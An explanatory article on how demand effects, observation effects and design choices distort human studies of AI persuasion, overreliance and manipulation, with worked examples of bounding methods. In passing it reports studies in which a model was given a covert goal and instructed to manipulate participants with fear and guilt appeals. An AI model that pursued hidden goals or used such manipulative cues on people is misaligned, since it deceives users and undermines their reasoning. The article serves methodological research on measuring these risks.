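# Experimental artifacts in human studies of AI persuasion, reliance and manipulation

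## Human studies of AI influence and how their results go wrong

Human studies of AI influence are experiments in which people talk with an AI system or receive its advice while researchers record changes in their beliefs, decisions or actions. Persuasion is intentional influence on what a person believes or does. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or undermines the person's reasoning. Overreliance is acting on an AI's advice when the AI is wrong. Most participants are crowdworkers, who do short paid tasks on online platforms such as Prolific and Mechanical Turk.

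Some of what human studies of AI influence measure comes from artifacts, which are features of the study itself that change its result. For example, if participants report a change of mind because they have guessed that the researchers hope for one, the rating scale will show persuasion that didn't happen. Artifacts that inflate a result can delay the release of a harmless system, while those that deflate it can lead to a harmful system being approved for release.

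### Why testing the model alone is not enough

Most safety testing avoids this difficulty by not involving people. Testers give a model a fixed set of prompts, called a benchmark, and score its answers. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark of manipulative behaviour, tested 13 models on 1,000 scenarios. An AI judge rated the 13,000 resulting samples for 15 manipulative strategies and added the ratings into a total. Four models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-v3.2, averaged above 30. This total doesn't measure whether anybody would have believed what the models wrote.

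For hateful or illegal content, a score of this kind may be enough, because the harm lies in the text. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study with 10,101 participants, calls manipulation "dyadic" because it involves two parties and succeeds only if the human changes. The researchers gave one version of a model a covert goal and told it to use manipulative cues such as appeals to fear or guilt. Another version received the covert goal without the instruction to manipulate. In conversations about public policy, cues appeared in 30.3% of the first version's replies and 8.8% of the second's. Both versions influenced people more than the control material did, but the researchers found no significant difference between the two. If cues were a good stand-in for harm, the first version should have changed many more minds.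 Appeals to fear and guilt were even associated with less change. In the finance and health experiments, the instructed version did better on some measures, and this inconsistency is itself a reason not to infer success from the text.

Studies with people are scarce. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Respondents across disciplines valued human research more than they practised it, and they named lack of time and money as the largest obstacles. One interviewee had planned a neuroscience-based study that would have cost about $300,000; another put the cost of a computational paper below $1,000. Not all interviewees trusted the existing trials. A policy manager at a non-profit described them as "really methodologically poorly designed and not controlled". Because there are few studies, people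 rely heavily on them, and their faults carry over into later work.

### The standard persuasion trial

The trial in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is representative of the usual design. Each participant first rated agreement with a British policy position on three scales from 0 to 100, which the researchers averaged. Software then randomly assigned each participant a conversation partner. In the treatment arms, the groups that receive the influence being tested, an AI or a human argued for the position. In the control arm, participants chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political subject. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or a machine. Persuasive conversations lasted two to ten exchanges, with a median length of 14 minutes, and afterwards participants answered the same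 three questions again. The treatment effect is the difference between the average final ratings of a treatment arm and the control arm, adjusted for first ratings and the issue.

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average before the conversation starts, so a later difference cannot be due to who was in them. The first rating improves precision because people differ from one another far more than a short chat is likely to change them. The control conversation accounts for the effects of time passing, typing messages to a stranger, and answering the same question twice, which both groups experience.

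Ordinary Prolific workers shifted opinion by 4.7 points relative to the control arm. Elite debaters, all at least semifinalists in a major international competition, shifted it by 8.3 points, and the AI systems shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters. Trials of this general kind can be very large. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants.

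The AI's measured advantage depends on what the control group does, which differs between studies. In the Google DeepMind experiments, control participants flipped through information cards that themselves favoured one side, so the result is not directly comparable with an advantage over small talk. The cards were unusually effective in the health experiments, and Akbulut and colleagues accept that this may partly explain why their AI looked weakest there.

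### The standard reliance trial

Reliance studies grew out of research on how people take advice from one another. In the judge-advisor framework, a "judge" answers a question, hears from an "advisor", and then decides. In AI studies, the advisor is a model. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that 20 had participants answer first, see the advice and then answer again. Twenty of the 22 also used lay people or crowdworkers as participants.

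*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) used a typical trial sequence. Participants read a profile of a person, made a binary prediction about that person, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw the AI's prediction with an explanation and had to identify the features the AI had highlighted, to check that they were reading carefully. Finally, they made a final prediction and rated their confidence again.

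The first answer is necessary because agreement is not the same as reliance. Someone who would have given the AI's answer anyway has relied on nothing. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) accordingly sets aside the cases in which the first answer and the advice already match, and sorts the remainder into four:

| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
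| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance |

Another convention, which about ten of the 22 reviewed studies follow, counts every acceptance of wrong advice as overreliance, whatever the person thought beforehand. The choice of convention can greatly change the result. In an invented example, the AI gives wrong advice on 100 two-way questions, of which participants first answer 60 correctly and 40 incorrectly. After seeing the advice, they abandon 15 of their 60 right answers and keep all 40 wrong ones. Under the broad convention, the overreliance rate is 55 out of 100, or 55%. If only the questions they first answered correctly count, the rate is 15 out of 60, or 25%.

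For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice, the fraction of the distance to the AI's figure that a person travels:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

A person who first estimates 100, receives an AI estimate of 200 and settles on 150 has a weight of advice of 0.5. This measures how far people follow the AI, but whether they should have followed it depends on the correct answer.

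All these measures fit a single question with a single piece of advice, but Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that they fit chatbots less well. Influence in a conversation spreads over many turns, an answer may be partly right, and questions about a career or a relationship often have no correct answer to score against. A user may also accept a chatbot's argument but reject its recommendation, and it is not obvious whether that counts as reliance.

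### Three kinds of validity

Validity is the degree to which a study supports the conclusion drawn from it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adapts a standard classification of validity, by the methodologists Shadish, Cook and Campbell, to trials that give people access to AI. Artifacts especially threaten three of its types of validity.

A study has internal validity if the treatment, as described, caused the measured difference. It lacks internal validity if control participants who are supposed to work unaided consult a chatbot in another window, since the trial then compares two groups that both used AI. It also lacks internal validity if people with AI access try harder, because the researchers will attribute the effects of that effort to the tool.

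External validity is whether a result holds for other people, settings and times. Akbulut and colleagues ran their experiments in Britain, the United States and India, and in 22 of 24 follow-up comparisons the Indian participants differed significantly from the British or American ones. An Indian regulator could therefore have drawn the wrong conclusion from a flawless trial run only in Britain.

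Construct validity concerns whether a measure captures what it is named after. The same Google DeepMind experiments counted changes in belief and behaviour after a conversation with a model that had a covert goal. Either a manipulative cue or a good argument may cause such a change, so the researchers call their measure "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy.

The scheme also includes statistical conclusion validity, which covers issues like sample size and precision. A larger sample reduces chance error and so narrows the margin of error, but it does not remove the bias caused by an artifact.

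People who run such trials know these difficulties. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners of "uplift" trials, which measure how much AI access improves human performance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* summarises the interviews as showing that fast-changing models, uneven experience with AI and leaky real-world settings strain all three kinds of validity.

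### The arithmetic of artifacts

Suppose that ratings would average some baseline if nobody tried to influence anyone and the study had no side effects. The treatment arm's average is then the baseline, plus the true effect, plus whatever the study itself adds in that arm. The control arm's average is the baseline plus whatever the study adds there. Subtracting one from the other removes the baseline:

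observed difference = true effect + artifact in the treatment arm − artifact in the control arm

In an invented example, the baseline rating is 50 and the true effect is 6 points. If an artifact raises ratings by 2 points in both arms, the averages are 58 in the treatment arm and 52 in the control arm. Both are too high, but the observed difference is still 6. If the artifact adds 5 points in the treatment arm and 1 in the control arm, the averages are 61 and 51, and the observed difference is 10. If it adds 1 point in the treatment arm and 5 in the control arm, the averages are 57 and 55, and the observed difference is only 2.

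An artifact can discredit a result if it affects one arm of a trial more than another, but its presence alone does not. Random assignment does not prevent this, because it balances who enters each arm, not what happens to them afterwards. In the trial by Hackenburg and colleagues, a participant whose partner has argued for a policy for 14 minutes has a better clue to the expected answer than one who has chatted about something neutral. Any wish to please the researchers would therefore tend to inflate the measured effect relative to the control arm. The comparison between AI and debaters is safer, since both groups of participants heard a case for the same side.

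Many reliance trials use a participant's own first answer in place of a control arm. A participant who knows that advice is coming may put little thought into that first answer. If so, a switch to the AI's answer partly measures how careless the first answer was.

The formula also assumes that artifacts add to the effect, but some may multiply it. If payment makes people read every message to the end, their extra attention increases the influence of a strong argument more than that of small talk. Subtracting the control arm's result cannot remove this difference, so the study measures a real effect of the conversation, but on attentive, paid readers.

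### From the study to ordinary use

An unbiased estimate from a study can thus be the wrong size for use outside it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a full conversation shifts opinion by 6 points and that a trial measures exactly 6. A campaign then offers the same chatbot to the public, but only one person in ten stays for the full conversation, and the other nine leave at once with their opinions unchanged. The average effect per person contacted is 0.6 points, so using the trial's result as a forecast for the campaign would overstate the effect tenfold. Hackenburg and colleagues say that such long exchanges are "demanding to reproduce outside a paid-survey context".

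Studies can also underestimate AI influence, because one session may miss effects that build up over many. This is the central concern of *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which describes a student who talks with an AI companion every day for months. Each reply passes a standard safety test, but together the conversations gradually shape the student's decisions and emotional dependence.

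Ibrahim and colleagues find three faults in current evaluations. Most are static because they score one reply to one prompt, although subtle effects can build up over repeated use and some model behaviours appear only after several turns. They assume a universal user, although people differ in expertise and state of mind, and models adapt to the person they are talking to. They also lack construct validity for harms of interaction, since they measure what a model can produce rather than how it affects people. Ibrahim and colleagues propose scenarios built around what users are trying to achieve, measures of change in people's beliefs, feelings and actions, and a deliberate choice among controlled experiments, logs of real conversations and simulated users. Logs show natural behaviour but make causes hard to establish, while controlled experiments can establish causes but only in an artificial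 setting.

The case against relying on model-only tests is convincing, but using human participants solves only some of the problems. A study of a single 14-minute conversation measures an effect on people, but not the effect of months of use. An average over thousands of participants can hide effects on the few who are most exposed. The authors do accept that once experiments have linked a model's behaviour to an effect on people, testers can look for that behaviour without participants, which is cheaper. But manipulative cues were not consistently linked to changed minds in the Google DeepMind experiments, which suggests that such links may be hard to find.

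### What depends on the answer

Conclusions about AI risk depend partly on how persuasive AI is, and the evidence for that comes largely from human studies. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again five to ten months later, the AI effect in that group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Both figures are evidence of influence, but they support very different forecasts. It is also unclear how much of the 12.9-point effect was a change of mind and how much was an experimental artifact.

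Studies may also overestimate or underestimate how much people over-rely on AI. The evidence usually comes from crowdworkers, and in nearly half of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the task was unrelated to the participants' expertise. People with little at stake may accept advice that they would check at work. But if a trial asks for their own answer first, they may think harder than they would when using a chatbot at home.

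AI's ability to manipulate people is the hardest of the three to study, because researchers are not allowed to inflict the harm they want to measure. Akbulut and colleagues used fictitious investment funds and food supplements, and explained the deception afterwards. Participants who risk only a small bonus may be easier to manipulate than they would be if their savings were at stake. But a short conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot may understate how well a system could manipulate a vulnerable person it has detailed information about.

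## Participants who guess the purpose of a study

Participants in an experiment often try to work out its purpose, and their conclusions can affect their answers. In *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (1962), the psychiatrist Martin Orne defined demand characteristics as "the totality of cues which convey an experimental hypothesis to the subject". He had noticed that participants would often complete boring and even noxious tasks because an experimenter told them to. He reasoned that they wanted to be "good subjects", who help the experimenter and serve science. His examples of cues included campus rumours, the recruitment notice, the experimenter and the procedure. Crowdworkers in an AI persuasion trial never meet an experimenter, so their cues come from the study's title, the consent form, the rating scales and the chatbot's behaviour.

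A demand effect is a change in responses that occurs when participants act on a guess about what the researchers expect. Two other effects do not require such a guess. People who answer more carefully only because they know that someone will read their answers show an observation effect. People who hide a prejudice because it would look bad show social desirability bias, which may shift results toward or away from the researchers' hypothesis.

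### Cue, belief and response

Corneille and Lush's *Sixty years after Orne's American Psychologist article* distinguishes between the cues in a study, the beliefs participants form, and what participants then do. Suppose a chatbot argues for a new tax. A participant takes this as a cue, concludes that the researchers expect her to agree more, and moves her agreement rating from 50 to 58. Any of these steps can fail. She may miss the cue, conclude that the researchers want her to keep her original view, or guess their expectation correctly and not care.

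Participants also differ in what they want. Helpful participants try to confirm the hypothesis they have guessed. Contrary ones work against it to assert their independence, and some try to sabotage the study, like the "survey trolls" who inflate estimates of belief in conspiracy theories. Others just want to finish and get paid. If they guess wrong, helpful participants may undermine the study's actual hypothesis, and contrary ones may support it.

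Corneille and Lush group people who are anxious about being judged with contrary participants. In a persuasion trial, the direction of this anxiety's effect is harder to predict, because someone afraid of looking gullible will keep their rating the same, while someone afraid of looking closed-minded will change it.

Demand effects can push results in either direction. Zizzo (2009), writing about economics experiments, argues that they are usually a problem only when they push towards the result the researchers predict. That is reasonable if the danger is a false discovery. But a developer may treat a finding of no persuasion as grounds for releasing a model, in which case participants who resist the chatbot because they think they should are just as much of a problem.

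A demand effect need not involve lying. Corneille and Lush distinguish participants who fake a response from those who deliberately imagine themselves into it and those who produce a real experience without noticing that they are doing so. They cite an experiment in which people had to say whether a sample of distilled water contained salt. There was none, yet in later interviews about 30% said they would testify at a murder trial that they had tasted it. A participant who expects to come round to a chatbot's view may likewise really come round, at least until the session ends. Asking for honesty would not remove an effect of this sort, because the participant is already being honest. (Beliefs about the AI, as opposed to the study, can also alter experience, but those are expectation effects.)

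### The argument that demand explains AI persuasion

Someone who thinks that demand explains the results of AI persuasion trials has to accept four premises:

1. Participants infer that the researchers expect them to move towards the chatbot's position.
2. They want to confirm that expectation.
3. They are able to shift their answers accordingly.
4. They shift them more in the treatment arm than in the control arm.

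Demand inflates the measured effect only when all four of these premises are true, and the amount then depends on how many participants they describe. If 30% of the treatment arm guess the aim, half of those want to help, and each helper gives a rating 10 points above their honest one, the arm's average rises by 0.3 × 0.5 × 10 = 1.5 points.

In the trial by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI shifted opinion by 12.9 points. If the same helpers, 15% of the arm, produced that whole shift, each would have to add 86 points on a 100-point scale, and hardly anyone has that much room to move. If 60% of participants were helpers, about 22 points each would be enough. Demand could therefore explain the whole effect only if a large majority of participants guessed the study's purpose correctly and most of those changed their answers to help, but it could explain part of the effect under much weaker conditions.

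### Whether participants infer the aim

Orne thought that some study designs reveal their purpose to participants. If researchers give a test twice with a treatment in between, he wrote, "even the dullest college student is aware that some change is expected". AI persuasion trials usually have this form. In Anthropic's *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024), for example, participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument of about 250 words in its favour, and rated the claim again. Anthropic acknowledged that some of them "may have felt compelled to report greater opinion shifts" to appear persuadable or to follow the instructions properly.

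The purpose of most survey experiments is harder to guess. A participant typically sees one version of a text, doesn't know that other versions exist, and answers the important question once, among many others. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) asked participants to pick the study's hypothesis from a list of six or seven. Of those who had received no information about it, 33% picked correctly, compared with about 15% expected from random guessing. The purpose must be far easier to guess when a chatbot argues for one side between two identical questions.

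Participants surely realise that the chatbot is trying to change their minds, but they may still not know what the researchers hope to find, since a persuader's goal differs from a study's hypothesis. A team that worries about AI manipulation might hope to find that people resist it, or might only want to know which of several models is most convincing. A participant who considers these possibilities has no obvious way to help the researchers get the result they want.

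Asking participants afterwards what they guessed does not reliably show whether they knew the hypothesis. Corneille and Lush describe a study by Nichols and Maner in which the researchers told participants the hypothesis at the start, yet none admitted in the final interview to knowing it. Participants who want to be "good subjects" may think they are supposed to seem unaware of it.

Questions can also overstate how many participants guessed a study's purpose. In the 1960s, psychologists disputed whether people come to like nonsense syllables that they have seen paired with pleasant words. Page used a 17-item questionnaire to identify participants who had understood the purpose of such an experiment, and found the effect only among them. Staats, whose earlier work had reported the effect, replied that such a thorough questionnaire practically required people to say they had seen through the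 study. A question about the study's purpose at the end of an AI trial has the same problem, so the rate of correct guesses may overstate or understate how many participants had worked out the purpose during the trial.

### Whether participants help when they know

Researchers don't need to detect guesses if they tell participants the hypothesis. Mummolo and Peterson did this when they repeated five well-known political science designs with more than 12,000 participants from Mechanical Turk and the survey company Qualtrics. In one design, participants read about a white supremacist group's request to hold a rally, with or without an emphasis on free speech, and said whether they would allow it. In the others, they chose between news items from outlets with different political reputations, considered using force against a country that was or was not a democracy, judged a welfare recipient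 who was unlucky or lazy, or assessed a job applicant with a stereotypically white or African American name.

Before the experiment, a random subset of participants received either a hint about the hypothesis or a full statement of it. In one survey, two groups received opposite hypotheses, each with a plausible justification. This matters because people who already prefer news from their own side will seem to obey a researcher who predicts that preference, even if the prediction had no effect on them. In three of the surveys, some participants also learned that they would earn a $0.25 bonus if their answers supported the hypothesis.

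Mummolo and Peterson then compared the treatment effect in informed and uninformed participants. Disclosure without payment did not increase the effect in any design. In the one borderline result, people who knew the hypothesis about partisan news were less likely to confirm it, but this did not recur in a second survey.

Payment on Mechanical Turk increased the effect of describing a country as a democracy by 14 percentage points and the effect in the welfare experiment by 5, though the second increase was on the border of statistical significance. The Qualtrics participants did not respond even to payment, and pooling all the experiments showed no detectable change. At least some crowdworkers, then, can produce the answers that a researcher wants, but they did so only when they were paid for it.

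In *Hey! Participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, Gaurav Sood suggested that disclosing the hypothesis may have made little difference because many participants did not take it in. Disclosure raised the share who could identify the hypothesis by at most 25 percentage points, and mostly by less than 10 in the Qualtrics samples. Suppose that disclosure informs an extra 15% of participants and increases the effect among them by 10 points. The average effect would rise by only 1.5 points, which a study could easily miss. Sood accepts that the experiments answer the narrower question of whether clear but not very prominent cues matter.

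Mummolo and Peterson identified people who had correctly guessed the hypothesis of the first experiment they took part in, and measured how they responded to the next one. The treatment effect was 6 percentage points larger for this group than for other participants, a difference that could be due to chance. Even if the difference were real and due entirely to demand effects, it would raise an average effect only from about 18 points to about 21, because correct guessers made up 38% of the sample. Mummolo and Peterson then subtracted 3 points from each of 40 effects in earlier research, and only two lost statistical significance.

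Three points would matter less for some AI results than for others. In the trial by Hackenburg and colleagues, three points is under a quarter of the 12.9-point AI effect, but almost two-thirds of the 4.7-point effect of ordinary crowdworkers acting as persuaders.

Inattention also protects survey experiments better than it protects AI trials. Participants can easily skip a line in the instructions, but would find it much harder to miss the direction of a chatbot's argument after exchanging messages with it for 15 minutes. We can therefore infer little about people who have understood a hypothesis from the finding that people ignore a stated one.

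Later studies nevertheless support Mummolo and Peterson's conclusion. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025) tested 2,254 people on Prolific, where many AI persuasion trials recruit. Disclosing the hypothesis significantly changed what participants believed about it, so at least some of them had read the disclosure. It had no detectable effect on how much money they gave away in a game, on their judgement of a moral dilemma, or, in the task closest to AI persuasion, on their response to an intervention meant to change attitudes towards a group. In *Experimental Evidence That Demand Characteristics Do Not Play a Dominant Role*, Nudler, Zvi and colleagues studied the long-disputed effect in which people come to like things that appear alongside pleasant ones. Telling participants the hypothesis, sometimes in reverse, hardly altered the effect.

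*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combined 252 results from 52 studies that deliberately gave participants cues about the hypothesis. On average, the cues moved responses towards the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's responses vary). But the results varied widely, and the predicted range for a new study ran from 0.89 standard deviations in favour of the hypothesis to 0.46 against it. The average is therefore a poor guide to any particular AI trial, where participants' beliefs about the hypothesis might greatly inflate the measured effect or hide part of a real one.

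### Performance as well as opinion

Two experiments from the IT University of Copenhagen, reported in *Demand characteristics in human–computer experiments* (Iarygina, Hornbæk and Mottelson, 2025), suggest that demand can affect performance as well as opinions, which are easy to misreport, and that it can arise in automated studies, where no experimenter is there to drop hints. In the first experiment, participants who were led to believe that they were evaluating a research-based keyboard typed better and rated the experience more highly.

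The other experiment in *Demand characteristics in human–computer experiments* concerned a well-known virtual reality illusion in which people feel that a virtual body is their own. Participants only had to think the experiment through, and they could infer the hypothesis from its design. They gave the answers that the hypothesis predicted even when they had not experienced the illusion.

These results are evidence against the idea that online participants are too inattentive to work out what a study expects. The keyboard result has more than one possible explanation. Participants may have tried harder to please the researchers, or they may have trusted the keyboard and typed with more confidence, which would be an expectation effect. In either case, their beliefs affected an objective score, and the same could happen in reliance trials that score people's accuracy with an AI tool.

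The thought experiment resembles what Orne called a quasi-control, in which people who have not received a treatment say how they would respond to it. Researchers could run one for AI persuasion by describing the trial to a new group, showing them the policy question and the side the chatbot takes, and asking what final rating they would give. If their answers reproduced the difference between the arms, demand would be a plausible explanation but, as Orne stressed, not a proven one, since people may simply be good at predicting how a sincere participant would react.

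### Whether the treatment arm shifts more

The fourth premise is easy to accept, because a neutral control conversation gives participants few clues to the study's purpose. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), an experiment on how conversations with six language models affect views on policy, the control participants talked to the chatbot about travel. The better such a conversation isolates the influence of the argument, the more it confines demand effects to the treatment arm.

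Stable ratings in a control arm are not evidence that people in the treatment arms answered sincerely. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of persuasion in spoken conversations, the first and final opinions in the control arm had a correlation of 0.94 (1 would be a perfect match). This is good evidence that opinions do not drift much by themselves, but the control participants had no reason to report a change. They may even have had a reason not to, if they took the repeated question as a test of consistency.

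Anthropic's 2024 study included a more demanding check, because its control participants did read a persuasive text. These texts were arguments by an earlier model, Claude 2, against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water. If participants were changing their ratings to match any argument they read, out of habit or obedience, they should have done so here too. The average change was close to zero, which rules out such automatic compliance, along with large errors from random answering.

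Anthropic's control condition, which used indisputable facts, could not detect people who comply only when they can do so without looking foolish. Someone may be willing to report slightly more support for regulating AI companions, a subject on which few people have firm views, and still refuse to deny that water freezes at 0°C. For the main experiment, Anthropic deliberately chose claims on which opinions were likely to be soft, and ratings of such claims are also the easiest to adjust out of politeness. Most participants either did not change their rating or raised it by one point on the seven-point scale. A one-point increase could reflect either persuasion or politeness.

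Differences between models in the same study are harder to explain by demand. Within each class of model, newer generations were more persuasive than older ones. Participants who wanted to please the researchers had the same reason to do so whichever model wrote the argument. A stronger argument might have given them a better excuse to change their answers, but demand alone probably would not produce a steady increase across generations. The ranking of the models is therefore more trustworthy than the absolute size of the effect for any one of them.

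### Putting bounds on demand

Researchers who cannot remove demand can try to estimate how much it could distort their results. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2017) proposes creating demand on purpose. Some participants read that they will "do us a favor" by choosing a higher number than they normally would, and others read the same request for a lower number. If these requests influence answers more than any demand already present in the study, the average answer without demand must lie between the two groups' averages.

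For a treatment effect, researchers push participants both ways in both arms and combine the extremes:

lowest effect = treatment average under the downward push − control average under the upward push

highest effect = treatment average under the upward push − control average under the downward push

In a hypothetical AI persuasion trial, the AI arm averages 62 when the researchers ask for lower ratings and 66 when they ask for higher ones. The control arm averages 54 and 57. The lowest effect is 62 − 57 = 5 points, and the highest is 66 − 54 = 12. If the same trial without these requests had found an effect of 9 points, the researchers could say that demand might have exaggerated or hidden part of it but could not have created all of it. The interval is 7 points wide because it adds the 4-point response to the requests in the AI arm to the 3-point response in the control arm.

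One of the method's two assumptions is that participants, on average, change their choices in the direction requested. This would fail if too many did the opposite. De Quidt and his co-authors checked this by having 1,002 people make the same choice twice, the second time with a request attached. About 65% changed their choice as requested, 30% did not change it, and only 5% changed it in the opposite direction.

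The push must also signal the researchers' wishes at least as strongly as the study already does. If it is too weak, the true answer may lie outside the bounds, but a very strong push may give bounds that contain the answer and are too wide to be useful. For this reason, de Quidt and colleagues also tested a milder wording, telling participants only that the researchers expected them to choose more, or less, than they normally would.

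*Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* reports seven online experiments with about 19,000 participants, covering 11 standard economics tasks. When participants were asked to respond higher or lower as a favour, the gap between the two groups ranged from about 0.25 standard deviations, for people doing a tedious task for pay, to about 1 standard deviation, for people deciding how much money to return to someone who had trusted them with it. With the milder wording, most gaps were between about 0.1 and 0.3. The version published in 2018 gives bounds that average 0.13 standard deviations and concludes that typical demand effects are probably modest.

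The two wordings changed participants' beliefs by similar amounts. In a game about giving money to a stranger, 65% of participants who were asked to give more as a favour thought the researchers wanted to find generosity, compared with 24% of those asked to give less. With the milder wording, the figures were 54% and 23%. Yet the request for a favour changed behaviour far more. Being asked for a result evidently motivates participants more than knowing that the researcher expects it, which partly reconciles these results with Mummolo and Peterson's. Their participants learned a hypothesis, but only those in a paid group were asked to support it.

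Sood's point about attention also has support. Among participants who correctly reported which way the researchers had pushed, the request for a favour shifted responses by around 1 standard deviation. If the participants in an AI trial have all understood the chatbot's position, they may resemble this group more than the average survey sample.

In one of the 11 tasks, participants alternately pressed two keys for ten minutes, either for no bonus or for one cent per 100 points. Even with the strong wording, the bounds on the effect of the bonus were 0.25 and 1.35 standard deviations. The lower bound was above zero, so demand could not have created the whole effect, but the upper bound was more than five times the lower.

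Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, used the same request for a favour to test whether a dishonest researcher could overturn the results of four standard comparisons in economics. They pushed the two sides of each comparison in opposite directions. In one comparison, they asked students to bid less than usual for a one-in-ten chance of winning $10, worth $1 on average, and more than usual for a nine-in-ten chance, worth $9. The students still overvalued the first, at $1.74, and undervalued the second, at $6.11. The pushes did not remove or reverse any effect that already had a direction, in any sample. In the large online samples, however, they did create an apparent effect where the team had expected none from earlier research.

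Winichakul and colleagues regard this as mostly good news, because economists usually care more about the direction of an effect than its size. It is less reassuring for AI safety. Few people doubt that a chatbot can change some opinions, and decisions about risk depend on how much it changes them. Those decisions may also depend on precise comparisons, such as whether a new model is any more persuasive than the last. The difference between two models may be close to zero, and demand effects did the most harm to results near zero in these experiments.

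### Bounds and AI persuasion

In the most recent assessment of the field, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) conclude that the evidence points to a limited impact, that good design is normally enough to deal with demand effects, and that bounding these effects works well where doubts remain. Their conclusions are about economics experiments, and they fit most of the tests in which researchers disclosed a hypothesis.

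How far this extends to AI persuasion depends on what counts as good design. Experimental economists usually conceal the hypothesis, show each participant only one version of the task, and pay participants according to their anonymous decisions. A typical AI persuasion trial asks the same question before and after a one-sided argument, and participants lose nothing by reporting an opinion they do not hold. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth found little evidence that real stakes made participants less responsive to pressure to respond a certain way, so the lack of monetary stakes may matter less than it seems. The more serious difference is that the design of AI persuasion trials makes their purpose easier to guess.

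No known AI persuasion study uses these bounds. The closest is *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), in which one group received a general warning and was told the language model's specific goals before talking to it. The study tests a defence against persuasion. It does not bound demand effects, because it did not tell this group what the researchers expected and had no matching group that was pushed in the opposite direction.

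Economics experiments can only suggest how wide the bounds might be. Suppose that opinion ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points and that each arm responds to the pushes by 0.13 standard deviations, the average in the 2018 paper. Each arm then moves by 3.25 points, and the interval for the treatment effect is 6.5 points wide. If the ordinary estimate lies in the middle of that interval, a measured effect of 12.9 points has a lower bound of about 9.7, and a measured effect of 4.7 points has a lower bound of about 1.5. On these assumptions, demand could not fully explain the largest AI effects, but it could account for most of a small one. Opinion change that lasts for months would be further evidence that demand is not the whole explanation.

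Researchers who only want to know whether demand has inflated an effect can measure the lower bound alone, which takes just two groups, a treatment group with a downward push and a control group with an upward push. The timing of the push is harder to get right. Participants who hear before the conversation that the researchers hope for less agreement may argue back more, so the push would weaken the persuasion itself when it was supposed to change only their wish to please. Placing the push after the conversation, just before the final rating, avoids this, but it may miss any demand that had already influenced how participants listened.

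## Participants who know they are watched or have been warned

Observation effects, in which people act differently because they know they are being watched, can occur even when participants haven't guessed the hypothesis. Suppose a participant asks a chatbot for tax advice, knowing that researchers will read the log. She checks the advice against a government website, which she would not do at home. Even if she has no idea whether the study is about trust, speed or screen layout, her extra care makes people look less prone to overreliance than they are.

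Mummolo and Peterson disclosed their hypothesis to some participants and not others, but this comparison cannot show whether knowing that one is in a study changes behavior. Both groups knew they were in a study, so any influence of that knowledge was present in both. Measuring it directly would require a comparison with people who do not know they are being studied.

### The Hawthorne effect

Observation effects are often called Hawthorne effects, after experiments in the 1920s at Western Electric's Hawthorne telephone factory near Chicago. In the usual account, output rose every time the experimenters changed the lighting, even when they made the room dimmer, because the workers were responding to the attention. Nobody had formally analysed the lighting data, and most people thought the records were lost, until Levitt and List recovered them. *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the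 Hawthorne Plant?* (Levitt and List, 2011) concluded that the reported patterns were "entirely fictional".

The day of the week may explain part of the reported Hawthorne effect. According to The Wilson Quarterly (2011), the experimenters changed the lighting on Sundays, when the factory was closed, and measured output on Mondays, when workers produced more whether or not there was an experiment. The reanalysis still found some weak signs of an observation effect. In a passage quoted in Organizations and Markets' *The Hawthorne Effect Revisited* (2009), Levitt and List report that output tended to be higher during experiments and responded more to the experimenters' changes in light than to natural ones.

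Evidence from outside the factory is also mixed. *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) covers 19 studies designed to measure whether taking part in research changes behaviour, all but one in the health sciences. Some tested the effect of answering questions about one's own behaviour, and others tested the effect of being watched or knowing about the study. Twelve of the 19 found a statistically significant effect of some kind.

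The studies with yes-or-no outcomes had a pooled odds ratio of 1.17, which would raise the share of people showing a behaviour from 50% to about 54%. In the five randomized trials among them, the ratio was only 1.06, and the margin of error included the possibility of no effect. The results varied so much that McCambridge and colleagues rejected the idea of a single Hawthorne effect. They also noted that researchers most often invoke it after the fact to explain a disappointing result. The review gives some reason to suspect such effects in AI studies, but it provides no standard correction for them, particularly as it left out effects on thoughts and feelings.

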